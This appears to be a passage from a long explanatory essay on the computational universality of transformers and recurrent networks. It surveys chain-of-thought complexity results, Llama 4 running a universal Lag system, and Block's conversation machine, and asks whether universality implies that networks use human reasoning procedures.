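The 2019 proof relies on some unrealistic assumptions. It assumes that activations are fractions of unlimited precision and that attention is "hard", which means all the weight goes to the tokens with the highest score. Real models usually spread the weight more widely. The proof also assumes that the model feeds its outputs back in as lists of exact fractions instead of words from a fixed vocabulary.

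The proof also needs positional encodings, which are numbers that represent each token's position. Real transformers have something similar. Pérez and colleagues showed that without positional encodings, the network's output depends only on the proportions of the different symbols. It would give the same output for ab and aabb, so it could not determine whether a string has an even number of a's.

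#### How many steps are enough?

Merrill and Sabharwal later found how the power of a chain depends on its length, under more realistic assumptions. Precision grows only with the logarithm of the total amount of text, though their attention is still idealised. Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran (2026), in *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought*, summarise the result in two parts. For any number of steps r that is at least n,

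- a transformer with a chain of about r steps can solve any problem that a Turing machine solves in r steps;
- a Turing machine can simulate a transformer with r steps in about r² + n² steps, ignoring logarithmic factors.

The squared terms arise because each new token can depend on all the earlier ones. Each of the r steps may involve up to n + r tokens, so the total work is about r(n + r).

With a linear number of steps, a transformer can do whatever a Turing machine can do in linear time. This includes the cup problem and any other task a finite automaton can perform. Such a transformer can't solve problems that take a Turing machine much more than n² steps.

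With a polynomial number of steps, a transformer can solve exactly the problems in P, the class that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. If a Turing machine solves a problem in n³ steps, a transformer can solve it with a chain of about n³ steps. Conversely, a Turing machine can simulate any chain of n³ steps in about n⁶ steps, which is still polynomial. Without a limit on the number of steps, transformers are universal.

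Le and colleagues proved that, for any ε above zero, transformers with about r^(1+ε) steps can solve some problem that transformers with about r steps cannot. For example, going from n steps to n^1.01 makes new problems solvable. It also follows that no fixed power of n steps is enough to solve every problem in P. Combining Merrill and Sabharwal's two results with a classical theorem about Turing machines gives only a coarser version, in which the longer chain has about r⁹ steps. To sharpen it, Le and colleagues added meaningless symbols to the input, which made the same number of steps smaller relative to the input's length. This let them show that if a small increase in steps added no power, a large increase would add none either, which contradicts the coarser version.

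These theorems describe what a model can do with a chain under some setting of its weights. He and colleagues tested what trained models lose without one. Erasing the chain lowered the accuracy of open-weight reasoning models by between 52 and 82 percentage points on two sets of mathematics problems, MATH-500 and AIME. Shuffling the chain's sentences did not lower accuracy, but shuffling its tokens lowered it as much as erasing the chain did. The drop shows that these models relied on what they had written. It does not prove that the problems require a chain, since nobody knows how well a single pass could do on them. He and colleagues' theorems also leave open whether the text is readable to people or accurately describes how the model reached its answer.

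### Loops, padding and constant precision

Precision that grows with the logarithm of the text's length is still an idealisation, because chips use number formats of fixed size. *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (Musat, 2026) cites two 2025 papers, by Li and Wang and by Jiang and colleagues, which prove that transformers with a chain of thought are universal even when their weights have constant precision. This is consistent with the limit on finite automata from the previous section, because the text adds memory as it grows.

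A network can also take more steps without writing anything. In a looped transformer, the output of a block of layers goes back into the same block. Musat describes one that adds a blank position to its context after every round. It is universal because the loop gives it unlimited time and the extra positions give it unlimited memory. Its weights come from a fixed, finite set of values, but its activations are exact fractions, so their precision is not constant.

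In *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*, Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2025) constructed transformers without a loop that simulate a universal Turing machine within given limits on time and tape. The number of layers grows in proportion to the time limit, and the context size in proportion to the tape. Special tokens at the start of the input represent the program, and the rest of the network acts as an interpreter. They note that a real transformer "cannot be strictly universal" because it has a finite number of layers and a finite context, so only the whole family of larger and larger transformers is universal.

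Padding means adding filler tokens, such as a row of dots, that carry no information. A transformer can process all of them in a single pass, so they allow more parallel computation but no more sequential steps. He and colleagues proved that a model given filler in place of a chain of thought can do only what a constant number of passes can do, which is still within TC0. But padding can help a model reach that limit. Merrill and Sabharwal showed in 2025 that transformers with polynomially many filler tokens can solve exactly the problems in a version of TC0 where a simple rule describes the circuits for every input length. If the transformer also repeats its layers about log n times, it can solve the problems in the corresponding version of TC1, whose circuits have depth proportional to log n.

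With this extra depth, a padded and looped transformer could solve the cup problem by merging 128 instructions pairwise in about seven rounds. A chain of thought would take 128 steps. Both would give the right answer, but only the chain of thought would track the cups through each instruction, as a person does.

The main results compare as follows:

| Result | Main assumptions | Resources | What the transformers can compute |
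|---|---|---|---|
| Merrill and Sabharwal's limit, in He and colleagues | Precision proportional to log n | One pass, fixed number of layers | Only problems in TC0 |
| Constant-precision limit, in *LED* | Constant precision | One pass, fixed number of layers | Only problems in AC0 |
| Short chains, in *LED* | Precision proportional to log n | About log n written steps | Still only problems in TC0 |
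| Merrill and Sabharwal's chain results, in Le and colleagues | Precision grows with the log of the text length; idealised attention | About n written steps | Everything in linear time, nothing much beyond n² time |
| The same | The same | Polynomially many written steps | Exactly P |
| Pérez and colleagues | Unlimited precision, hard attention, positional encodings | Unlimited outputs | Universal |
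| Shaw and colleagues | A separate transformer for each time and tape limit | Layers grow with time, context with tape | Any Turing machine, within those limits |
| Musat | Constant-precision weights, exact activations, hard attention | Unlimited loops and a growing context | Universal |
| Merrill and Sabharwal on padding | Idealised attention | One pass, polynomially many filler tokens | Exactly (uniform) TC0 |
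| The same, with loops | Idealised attention | The same filler, with layers repeated about log n times | Exactly (uniform) TC1 |

### Making a particular language model universal

In most of these proofs, a mathematician chooses the weights. *Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding* (Lewandowski, Machado and Schuurmans, 2026) examines whether an existing language model is universal with the weights it already has.

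A language model has a maximum input length, called its context window, so its input cannot serve as an unlimited tape. Lewandowski and colleagues instead kept the text in a separate string of any length. The model reads a small part of the string at a time, starting at the beginning. The system appends the model's output to the end of the string, then moves the window forward by one symbol. An ordinary chatbot with a sliding window would keep the latest text in view and ignore the beginning.

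#### Lag systems

This procedure matches a Lag system, a model of computation that the logician Hao Wang introduced in 1963. A Lag system has a list of rules and a string of symbols. At each step, it finds the rule for the symbols at the front of the string, adds that rule's output to the end, and deletes the first symbol. If every rule reads two symbols and outputs a copy of the first, the string 1 0 1 # becomes 0 1 # 1, then 1 # 1 0, then # 1 0 1, and then 1 0 1 # again. Other rules can change symbols as they pass the front. A Lag system always reads from the front of its string, unlike a Turing machine, whose head moves along its tape.

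Lewandowski and colleagues started with a universal Turing machine that has only 15 states and 2 symbols, which Turlough Neary and Damien Woods published in 2009. They used a compiler to convert it into a Lag system with 249 symbols and 1,857 rules. Each rule reads two symbols. All but 14 output one symbol, which keeps the string at the same length. The other 14 output two, which lengthens the string. Without them, the system could never use more memory than its input took up.

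#### The system prompt for Llama 4

A finite test is enough to show that a model can run this system on every possible input. If the model gives the right output for each of the 1,857 rules, it gets every step right, and therefore any sequence of steps. This requires the model to always give the same output for the same input, so Lewandowski and colleagues fixed the random seeds and always took the most probable token.

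They ran the test on Llama-4-17B-128E-Instruct, a model from Meta whose weights anyone can download. They represented each of the 249 symbols by a pair of tokens and listed all the rules in a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that precedes every input. They found its wording by automated trial and error, using feedback about which rules the model had got wrong. With the final prompt, the model executed all 1,857 rules correctly. They had earlier done the same with Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, but Google retired it, so other researchers could no longer check the result.

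In this set-up, the model looks up a pair of symbols in a list and copies out the answer. A clerk with a printed table could do the same. The model becomes universal only in combination with a simple program that moves the window and a string that can grow without limit. Lewandowski and colleagues do not count the string as an extra memory device, because language models always add their output to a text. But the finite model can't hold the whole string, so its memory has to be outside the model. The neurons of McCulloch and Pitts needed an external tape for the same reason.

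#### Networks with random weights

Lewandowski and colleagues then ran the test on networks that had never been trained. A random network can't follow a prompt in English, so they used a codebook made of two small networks. The encoder learned to translate each of the 249 symbols into an input for the random network, and the decoder learned to translate the outputs back into symbols. Training changed only the encoder and decoder.

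The experiments tested an attention-based network, a recurrent network, and a network that adjusts a small internal network as it processes each input. Each kind had a minimum size below which no codebook worked. With 64 dimensions, every run succeeded across 30 random initialisations. The search for a codebook could take up to 20,000 training iterations, though some runs finished after about 1,000.

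Because the codebook was trained on all 1,857 rules, the rules may be partly in the codebook rather than in the network. Information about the rules has to enter somewhere, as it did through Llama's prompt. However, the encoder handles one symbol at a time, while each rule depends on two, so the random network has to combine the two symbols.

Lewandowski and colleagues conclude that training improves a language model's "programmability", meaning how easy it is to find a prompt that produces a desired behaviour, but is not the source of its computational power. A person can direct a trained model in ordinary language, but needs a specially constructed code for an untrained one. Since untrained networks pass the same test, universality is not evidence of what a network has learned, which matters for the last step of the argument in the first section.

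Lewandowski and colleagues also argue that language models fail at planning or reasoning because of the prompt, not because of an inherent computational limit. This holds only if the model can take as many steps as the task requires. A model that has to answer in a single pass stays within TC0 whatever its prompt. Even with unlimited steps, the existence of a suitable prompt doesn't mean that anyone can find it, or that the calculation will finish in a reasonable time. They acknowledge both difficulties.

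### A fixed transformer that can imitate others

*Fixed Universal Transformers* (Liu, Andoni and Hsu, 2026) uses "universal" in a different sense. Its fixed transformer can simulate every transformer of a certain size, rather than every Turing machine. To make it simulate a particular transformer, one changes only the input embedding, the table that converts tokens into activations, and leaves the internal weights alone. The embedding describes the target transformer, much as a program on a universal Turing machine's tape describes the machine to be simulated.

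The construction has to allow for every route that information can take through the target. Each layer of a transformer contains several attention heads, separate copies of the attention mechanism that run in parallel. With H heads in each of L layers, information can pass through any of H^L sequences of heads. The embedding in the fixed transformer has a separate block of numbers for each sequence of heads. The fixed transformer's internal weights are all 0 or 1 and only direct each block to the right place.

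For two or more heads, the number of dimensions that the embedding needs is

m = 2H(H^L − 1)/(H − 1) × d + H^L × d_in

where d is the size of each head and d_in is the size of the target's input. With 2 heads, 3 layers, d = 28 and d_in = 30, this gives 784 + 240 = 1,024 dimensions. With 32 heads and 32 layers, H^L alone is more than 10^48. Liu and colleagues also proved that any method that reproduces the target's attention patterns exactly needs at least H^(L/2) dimensions, so a cleverer version of the same approach would not make it practical for large models.

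If the embedding is large enough, random internal weights work with probability 1, because they fail only if they satisfy certain exact equations. These proofs cover attention-only transformers, and Liu and colleagues extend them to some more realistic designs. The proofs don't cover standard layer normalisation, a step that rescales activations and can add a learned constant. If the input is all zeros, changing the embedding has no effect, so the fixed transformer can't imitate two targets that add different constants.

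Like Lewandowski and colleagues, Liu and colleagues leave a network's random weights unchanged and put the program in its input. Their transformer makes a single pass and has the same number of layers as its target, so with precision proportional to log n it stays within TC0, however its embedding is set. The random networks of Lewandowski and colleagues can instead run for any number of steps and add to their string as they go, which makes universality in Turing's sense possible.

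Liu and colleagues also tested whether ordinary training could find good embeddings. They trained only the embedding and the output layer, and kept the other weights fixed at either designed or random values. On checking whether parentheses balance, the designed version reached 100% accuracy and the random one 94.4%. In a harder task, the network had to find a symbol's latest earlier occurrence, move to the symbol after it, and repeat. With three such look-ups, guessing gives 20% accuracy. An attention-only transformer reached 99.5% with all its weights trained, but the designed version reached only 39.2% and the random one 32.6%. Liu and colleagues attribute the poor results to the difficulty of training. When they added layer normalisation and connections that let activations skip a layer, the designed version reached 100% and the random one 92.6%, although their proof does not cover networks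 with standard layer normalisation.

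## Does the ability to run any algorithm imply running the human one?

No, universality means only that some program, or some setting of the weights, would make a network carry out a human procedure. It does not show which procedure a trained network uses, because most tasks can be done by many procedures and even networks with random weights can be universal. But it does refute the claim that networks cannot, even in principle, reason as people do.

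### "Some weights" and "these weights"

The theorems about recurrent networks and transformers have roughly this form:

*For every algorithm A, there is a setting of the weights w such that a network with weights w runs A.*

The argument needs a conclusion about one algorithm and one setting:

*The network with the trained weights w\* runs the human algorithm H.*

The first statement implies that some setting runs H, but not that w\* does. Inferring that w\* runs H is what logicians call a quantifier shift, because it treats "for every A there is some w" as if the same w would work for every A. Similarly, every telephone number can be dialed with some sequence of key presses, but you can't infer from this whom the person at the next desk is calling.

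For a model such as Llama 4, the weights stay fixed and the program goes into the prompt. The theorem then guarantees what Lewandowski and colleagues call "the existence of a prompt for any computable behaviour". The prompt "What is 38 + 47?" is different from the one with the 1,857 rules, and the existence of the prompt with the rules is not evidence of how the model answers the addition question.

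According to *Superintelligence's goals are likely to be random*, a post on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and AI, language models can implement any algorithm, but when a network learns, "we have no control over which algorithms it will end up implementing". Researchers have written compilers that turn program code into a language model's weights, which shows that some weights run a given algorithm. Finding out which algorithms an existing model runs would require a decompiler that turns its weights back into code, and nobody knows how to build one.

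In the comments, readers disputed whether transformers are universal at all, partly because a model with fixed positional encodings can't number the squares of an endless tape. The post's author replied that no physical computer or brain could have an endless tape either, since a large enough tape would collapse into a black hole. The quantifier shift is a mistake even if every transformer is universal.

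### Many procedures for one function

The gap between "some weights" and "these weights" matters partly because very different procedures can compute the same function, such as sorting a list. Selection sort finds the smallest number in the list, swaps it into first place, and repeats this on the rest of the list. Merge sort sorts neighbouring pairs, merges the pairs into sorted groups of four, and continues until the whole list is one sorted group. To merge two groups, it repeatedly compares their first remaining numbers and takes the smaller.

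| Stage | Selection sort | Comparisons | Merge sort | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 7 2 8 5 1 6 4 3 | | 7 2 8 5 1 6 4 3 | |
| 1 | 1 2 8 5 7 6 4 3 | 7 | 2 7 5 8 1 6 3 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 1 2 8 5 7 6 4 3 | 6 | 2 5 7 8 1 3 4 6 | 6 |
| 3 | 1 2 3 5 7 6 4 8 | 5 | 1 2 3 4 5 6 7 8 | 6 |
| 4 | 1 2 3 4 7 6 5 8 | 4 | | |
| 5 | 1 2 3 4 5 6 7 8 | 3 | | |
| 6 | 1 2 3 4 5 6 7 8 | 2 | | |
| 7 | 1 2 3 4 5 6 7 8 | 1 | | |
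| Total | | 28 | | 16 |

Selection sort and merge sort start with the same list and produce the same sorted list, but they have no intermediate lists in common. For 1,000 numbers, selection sort makes 499,500 comparisons and merge sort makes fewer than 9,000.

Every computable function has infinitely many programs, because adding a step with no effect gives a new program for the same function. A sorting program, for example, could first reverse the list twice. Most people would call these variants the same method. But a sorting program can also use selection sort for lists up to some length and merge sort for longer ones, and any two programs with different cutoffs will sort some lists differently.

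Another method sorts a list without comparing its numbers. For lists of eight single digits, a table can hold all 100 million possible lists, each beside its sorted version, and the program looks up the answer.

### Block's conversation machine

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block extended the idea of a table of answers to conversation by imagining a machine that can chat by teletype for an hour. A large team of programmers first lists every possible hour-long exchange in which one party's remarks all make sense. To make the machine's answers convincing, they write what a particular person, such as Block's Aunt Bertha, would say. When a judge types sentence A, the machine finds the exchanges that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B. If the judge answers with C, the machine finds the exchanges that begin with A, B, C and types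 the fourth sentence of one of them. A smaller version stores a tree, with a branch for each remark the judge might make and one reply to each.

The machine would give sensible answers to anything the judge typed, but in Block's view it "has the intelligence of a toaster". Any clever pun it made would be one that a programmer had thought of in advance. Block concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processing that produces it. A later reply, *Behaviorism and psychologism*, argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour, rather than its internal processes, shows that it lacks intelligence. Either way, the machine looks up recorded sentences, and people do not converse that way.

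Block thought a mind could be intelligent without using human procedures. He imagined Martians who trade with us and enjoy our films, but whose minds work as if their designers had made different engineering choices. For example, one designer might have a mind draw inferences directly from English sentences, while another might have it translate them into a logical notation first. Block thought it would be "crude human chauvinism" to call the Martians unintelligent. By the same reasoning, a network that solves a problem by a non-human method may still be intelligent in how it solves it.

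Block argued that the conversation machine refutes a definition of intelligence even if nobody could build it, because it only has to be logically possible. The obstacle to building it is the number of possible conversations. The psychologist George Miller and colleagues estimated that English has about 10^30 grammatical sentences of 20 words. If 10^15 of them make sense (a figure Block chose arbitrarily) and an hour's conversation takes 100 sentences, there are 10^1500 possible conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe.

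The objection is stronger for real networks. None could store 10^1500 exchanges, so a network that converses well must use something more compact than a complete table. But this rules out only one alternative to the human procedure. Selection sort and merge sort, for example, are both compact, and storage limits alone don't determine which one a network would learn.

### Simulating a procedure and using it

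Block also described a machine that needs no enormous table. It starts with the position, velocity and charge of every particle in a philosopher's body, and computes how they will move, including those in the typing fingers. It repeats the calculation to continue the conversation. Block thought this machine would be computing the paths of particles to mimic someone doing philosophy, without doing philosophy itself. Functionalists, who define mental states by their causal roles, could reply that a sufficiently detailed simulation has the philosopher's thoughts as well.

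One can accept the functionalist reply and still distinguish between using a procedure natively and simulating it through an interpreter, a program that carries out other programs one instruction at a time. Suppose someone translates the school method of addition into the symbols of the Lag system that Llama 4 can run. The whole system would then go through the human steps, and the carried 1 would appear in encoded form on the string. In each forward pass, however, the model would only match two symbols to an entry in its list of rules, as it would if the string encoded a chess program. The simulation would also be slow, because the window moves one symbol at a time. With a string of 1,000 symbols, the model needs about 1,000 steps before a symbol it has just written comes back into view.

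If the user removes the rules and asks for 38 + 47, the model uses whatever method it learned in training, which may not involve carrying. A model uses a procedure natively when its own weights generate the steps, without a program supplied by someone else. The fourth statement of the original argument is about native use, but the proofs that use universal machines show only that a network can act as an interpreter.

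There are cases in between. A child may at first follow a teacher's instructions for carrying line by line, and later add without thinking of them. If a user tells a language model in English to add column by column, the prompt outlines the procedure, but the model has to fill in the details, such as what "carry" means.

A person could also simulate a neural network by hand. Llama 4 uses about 17 billion weights for each token, so a clerk who had the full list of weights and did one multiplication per second would need more than 500 years to produce one token. The clerk would be running the network's procedure, but this would not show that the clerk normally talks that way. If universality implied shared procedures, it would be equally strong grounds for concluding that people think like transformers as that transformers think like people.

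### What untrained networks have in common with trained ones

A universal network does not have to use human procedures. If it did, the networks with random weights from the previous section would use them too, because they passed the same test of universality as Llama 4. But nobody had trained those networks on anything people had written or done, so there is no reason to expect human methods in them.

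Even simpler systems are universal. In the comments on *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment*, a 2023 LessWrong post, the user cfoster0 mentions computers with a single type of instruction and Rule 110, a row of cells, each on or off. Each cell's next state depends only on its current state and those of its two neighbours. With the right starting pattern, the row can simulate any Turing machine, but this is no evidence that Rule 110 adds numbers by carrying digits.

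The same point can be put in terms of probability. Let H be the hypothesis that a trained network uses the human procedure, and let U be the fact that it is universal. If the network would be universal whether or not H is true, then

P(U | H) = P(U | not H) = 1, and so, by Bayes' theorem, P(H | U) = P(H).

Learning that the network is universal therefore doesn't change the probability that it uses the human procedure. Evidence that it does has to be an observation that would be less likely if the network used another method.

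The random networks needed a specially trained codebook, while Llama 4 could follow a prompt that was partly in English. This difference comes from training on human text, so someone who cites it to defend the argument is claiming that such training gives networks human procedures. That may be true of some tasks, but it is a different argument from the one based on universality.

### Hadley's objection

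The cognitive scientist Robert Hadley objected in *Cognition and the Computational Power of Connectionist Networks* (1999) that the networks in the universality proofs are unlike anything that learns. Hadley argued that they need infinitely precise weights and units, and are at least as "brittle" and "hand-crafted" as conventional programs.

Siegelmann and Sontag's network illustrates all three complaints. They designed it by hand, down to the individual weights. It is brittle because popping a symbol from a stack multiplies the stack's value, and any error in it, by 4. Ten pops in a row multiply an error by 4^10, or about a million, so an error of one millionth grows to cover the entire range of the activation. The complaint about precision applies to the network's activations but not to its weights.

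The complaint about precision does not apply to Llama 4, an ordinary trained model running on ordinary chips. But the model runs the universal Lag system only with a specially constructed prompt, so the prompt is hand-crafted instead of the weights.

The theorems state only that suitable networks exist, so Hadley's objection doesn't make them false. Hadley mainly asked how a network could acquire the weights it needed. The weights could be innate, or come from supervised training (with target outputs) or unsupervised training (without them). Hadley doubted that any of these could supply the weights for abstract reasoning, planning or forming theories. Supervised training, for example, needs a sample of correct outputs, which a scientist looking for a new theory doesn't have.

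These doubts about training now look too pessimistic, because engineers use backpropagation to train networks that write proofs and plan long tasks. They largely avoid the problem of missing answers by training the networks to predict existing text, then rewarding them for solutions that pass a check. Training can therefore find weights that perform these tasks, but those weights may not contain the procedure a person would use.

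#### When the task fixes part of the procedure

Hadley was more hopeful about recurrent networks that imitate finite automata, because such automata can in principle model many computable functions that turn one string of symbols into another. Hadley also discusses Casey's 1996 theorem that if a recurrent network performs the same computation as a finite automaton, its states must model those of the smallest automaton that can perform that computation.

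Suppose a network adds two numbers. It receives their digits in pairs, starting from the right, and has to output each digit of the answer before the next pair arrives. If one sequence of pairs leaves a carry and another doesn't, the correct output for the next pair differs. The network must therefore be in a different state after each sequence, so its state has to record the carry in some form.

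So a task can sometimes force a network to use part of the human procedure. But this depends on the order in which the digits arrive and on having to answer each column immediately, not on universality. A transformer that receives both numbers before it answers does not have to work column by column, and can compute all the carries in parallel.

### What universality does refute

Universality matters most as a reply to the view that networks lack the computing power for human reasoning. Lewandowski and colleagues cite papers from 2023 to 2025 arguing that language models can't plan, can't reason logically or mathematically, or can't correct their own reasoning without outside feedback. A system that can simulate every computer can carry out any form of reasoning that a computer can. So if these are claims about what any language model could compute, universality refutes them, at least for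 models that can write as much intermediate text as they need.

Universality also shows that a network can follow rules using only simple arithmetic, such as multiplying and adding numbers. Siegelmann and Sontag's network follows the rules of any Turing machine exactly, using only such arithmetic.

However, the papers also report that particular models failed particular tests, and universality is not a reason to dismiss those failures. Even if a model would have succeeded with a prompt nobody has found, it failed with the one it was given, and an explanation of how it works has to account for what it did with that prompt.

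### Are people universal reasoners?

Some writers believe that universality sets human thought apart. The physicist David Deutsch calls people "universal explainers", able in principle to understand anything that can be understood. Proponents of this view often point to chimpanzees, which could never develop mathematics or physics no matter how much time they had. A superintelligent machine, by contrast, might only do faster what human civilisation could eventually do on its own.

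*A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment* presents a computational version of this view, arguing that human intelligence is Turing-complete because people can imagine and model any mathematical object. When something is too complicated to keep in mind, they group its parts into a simpler whole. For example, a long series of chess moves becomes a strategy, and a mass of traders becomes a market. People can use pen and paper for whatever still doesn't fit. The author adds that new kinds of object keep appearing, from molecules to governments, so any generally capable agent must be capable "in the exact sense that humans are".

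The author also argues that if generality came in degrees, people should come across animals whose successful behaviour they can't make sense of, such as octopuses that benefit from a series of actions for no reason anyone can find. The author thinks this never happens. In the comments, cfoster0 replied that animals and the universe were incomprehensible to us at first, and that people came to understand them through a great deal of cumulative work.

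Other commenters questioned whether people are universal in any useful sense. One wrote that the conscious mind can reliably follow only tens of steps of a program. Another saw a sharp line between universal and lesser minds only if memory and speed are unlimited, and otherwise saw a wide range of abilities. Working on paper largely overcomes the first limit, as it does for Turing's clerk, although the clerk also needs patience and discipline. The second objection is harder to answer because no actual mind has unlimited memory or speed.

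Even if people are universal reasoners, other universal reasoners need not think the way people do. The author's phrase "in the exact sense that humans are" refers to the range of problems an agent can handle. Two agents could handle the same range by different methods, just as selection sort and merge sort both sort any list.

### Is general intelligence a planning algorithm?

In a discussion with cfoster0 under the same post, its author said that a universally capable system needs two things. One is Turing-completeness, in the form of a mechanism that can build a model of any environment, including an abstract one. The other is general intelligence, which the author defines as an algorithm that can plan with any such model. Turing-completeness is thus a prerequisite for general intelligence, but isn't the same thing. In the author's view, a mind that had the mechanism but not the algorithm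 could model a new situation but would have to learn how to act in it by trial and error.

The author's example is a person who has forgotten noughts and crosses, hears the rules again and has an hour to think before playing against a machine that moves at random. The person would probably win easily. The author doubts that this would come mainly from playing practice games in the head, and thinks the person would look at the rules and quickly see, for instance, that the centre square is a good one to take.

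cfoster0 objected that computers became Turing-complete decades ago, and that researchers have since combined them with planning algorithms in many ways. One example is AIXI, a theoretical agent that plans with every computable model of its environment. As far as cfoster0 knew, neither AIXI nor its practical approximations had brought improvements as large as those from other changes. On this view, people differ from other animals mainly because language and culture have let them accumulate better concepts and heuristics. Animals plan with learned abstractions too, so there is no need for a special human algorithm.

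The author answered that general intelligence is an algorithm for producing those concepts and heuristics. In cfoster0's view, this was true only at a level of description that left out the most important details. The author eventually suggested that further progress would require mathematical models and experiments.

cfoster0 is right that universality alone can't explain why some systems reason well and others don't, since ordinary computers have always been universal. The author agrees, so the theory also requires a planning algorithm. But the exchange contains no test that would settle whether a single algorithm accounts for the difference.

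Both views need a further premise to support the idea that networks come to use human procedures. On the author's view, a sufficiently general network would have a planner that accepts any model, as people supposedly do. But there are many such planners. One might consider every possible first move before any second move, while another might follow one line of play to the end before trying the next. On cfoster0's view, a network might resemble people to the extent that it had picked up their concepts and heuristics, perhaps from their writing. Researchers would have to check which ones it had picked up and whether it used them as people do.

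Universality therefore implies only that for any procedure a person could write out as exact rules, some network could run it, given enough steps, memory and precision. To show that a particular trained network does run it, one needs evidence about what training favours or what happens inside that network.

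## What would show that two systems run the same algorithm?

Two systems run the same algorithm if their intermediate steps correspond at some stated level of detail. Matching answers can't establish this, and matching speeds are only indirect evidence. With a neural network, researchers can test the steps more directly by changing an activation and checking whether the output changes as the algorithm requires. This comparison needs a rule for translating one system's states into the other's, and almost any two systems will match if the rule can be arbitrarily complicated.

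### When two programs count as the same

Euclid's algorithm finds the largest number that divides two given numbers exactly. Euclid repeatedly subtracted the smaller number from the larger. Modern textbooks usually divide instead, and keep the remainder. A third version keeps the distance to the nearest multiple, which may lie above or below. For 44 and 12, the three versions run as follows:

| Version | Successive pairs | Answer |
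|---|---|---|
| Subtraction | 44, 12 → 32, 12 → 20, 12 → 8, 12 → 8, 4 → 4, 4 | 4 |
| Division | 44, 12 → 12, 8 → 8, 4 | 4 |
| Nearest multiple | 44, 12 → 12, 4 | 4 |

Blass, Dershowitz and Gurevich (2008), in *When are two algorithms the same?*, point out that people use the name "Euclidean algorithm" for versions that subtract repeatedly and versions that divide. There are good reasons to distinguish them, since the subtraction version is slower and a child who has not yet learned to divide could carry it out. Yet on a Turing machine that represents numbers as rows of marks, the natural way to divide is to subtract repeatedly, so the subtraction and division versions can become the same program.

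Blass and colleagues argue that no single, precise relation between programs captures what people mean by "the same algorithm". One reason is that the answer depends on the purpose. Suppose one program's output is the input to a second program. A computer can store the whole intermediate output, which takes more memory, or recalculate each character whenever the second program needs it, which takes more time. A programmer who is short of memory will treat these as different algorithms, while another may regard the difference as a detail.

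Small changes to an algorithm can also add up. Quicksort picks one number from a list as a "pivot", separates the smaller numbers from the larger ones, and repeats this on each part. A common variant looks at three numbers and uses the middle one as the pivot. Using five or seven numbers instead hardly seems to make a new algorithm. If the sample keeps growing, the program eventually examines the entire list to find its first pivot, and few people would still call that ordinary quicksort. Yet if each version is the same algorithm as the next, the first and last should be the same too.

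Noson Yanofsky's *Towards a Definition of an Algorithm* defines algorithms as groups of programs that are "essentially the same", but acknowledges that which programs belong in the same group is "really a subjective decision".

Anyone who claims that two systems run the same algorithm has to specify the level of detail. A network adds by the school method, at the level of columns and carries, if it records each carry and uses that record in later steps. The network and a person who uses that method may still have nothing in common at a finer level, such as how the person remembers that 8 and 7 make 15.

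### Strong equivalence and timing

Two systems are weakly equivalent if they compute the same function, and strongly equivalent if they also use the same algorithm to compute it. The school method and the rounding method of addition, for example, are only weakly equivalent. *Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm*, by the philosopher David Buller, defines two weakly equivalent procedures as strongly equivalent if each intermediate state of one corresponds to exactly one state of the other, and corresponding states always lead to corresponding states.

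Psychologists can't see a person's intermediate states, so they have looked for indirect signs of them. Zenon Pylyshyn proposed one in "Constraining Functional Architecture", a chapter of *Computation and Cognition* (1984) about the basic operations that a mind performs directly. He suggested comparing how the number of steps grows as the input changes. Selection sort makes 28 comparisons for 8 numbers and 120 for 16, while merge sort makes at most 17 and 49. A faster processor shortens every run without changing this pattern, so the pattern can distinguish the two methods even on different machines. Pylyshyn considered a matching pattern necessary but not sufficient for strong equivalence.

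To apply this to people, a psychologist has to assume that reaction time increases with the number of basic steps, which can be wrong. On a computer, a delay may reflect only how far a disk arm had to travel. People who scan a mental image may take longer over longer distances because they are imitating the time it would take to scan a real scene.

Universality also makes reaction times harder to interpret. A person can follow the rules of any other machine, and could even pause for the right length of time at each step. The reaction times would then reflect the simulated machine rather than the person's own basic operations. Pylyshyn replied that every method rests on assumptions, which researchers come to trust as they continue to produce useful results. One such assumption is that regularities on the scale of 20 to 100 milliseconds per operation come from basic operations.

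Several procedures can fit the same reliable timings. *Cognitive Architectures*, a chapter of Michael Dawson's *What Is Cognitive Psychology?*, makes this point about experiments in which people search a memorised list.

Psychologists therefore combine timing with other evidence. They ask people to think aloud, although people leave out steps and sometimes invent a tidy explanation afterwards. They also study mistakes. A child who answers 35 to 52 − 27 has probably subtracted the smaller digit from the larger in each column. Pylyshyn describes how John Seely Brown and Richard Burton explained many of children's apparently random subtraction errors by working out detailed faulty procedures like this one.

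### Anderson's argument

The psychologist John Anderson argued that behaviour, even including reaction times, can't settle whether two systems run the same algorithm. He was writing during a dispute over whether mental images are stored like pictures or as "propositions", abstract statements about what the image contains. In *The Status of Arguments Concerning Representations for Mental Imagery* (1978), he proved that a theory of one kind can often mimic a theory of the other.

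Suppose that, according to the first theory, a person encodes a stimulus S as a representation E(S), transforms it by a process T, and turns the result into a response by a process D. The response is D(T(E(S))). Now take a function f that translates each representation into a different format without merging any two of them, and whose inverse f⁻¹ is computable. The second theory uses these processes, where the rightmost operation comes first:

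- E\* = f E
- T\* = f T f⁻¹
- D\* = D f⁻¹

Its response is D\* T\* E\* = D f⁻¹ f T f⁻¹ f E = D T E, because each f⁻¹ cancels the f beside it. The two theories therefore predict the same response to every stimulus. They also go through corresponding steps, so they predict the same reaction times if corresponding steps take equally long.

Anderson applied this to an experiment in which people judged whether a tilted letter was normal or a mirror image. In the picture theory, the mind holds a grid of filled and empty squares and rotates it a little at a time until the letter is upright. In the propositional theory, it holds a list of the letter's lines and their angles, and changes the angles a little at a time. If each step is 10 degrees, a letter tilted by 120 degrees takes 12 steps in both theories. Anderson concluded that a theory has to specify the representation and the process together,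 since a change in one can make up for a change in the other. Anderson thought that establishing which format people use would require decisive physiological data.

Hayes-Roth (1978), in *Distinguishing theories of representation*, replied that the theorem does not support this conclusion. Hayes-Roth rejected the assumption, among others, that an invertible function connects the states of rival theories. For example, no function can recover a detail that one format discards and the other keeps. Hayes-Roth also argued that a difference in representation can change performance qualitatively.

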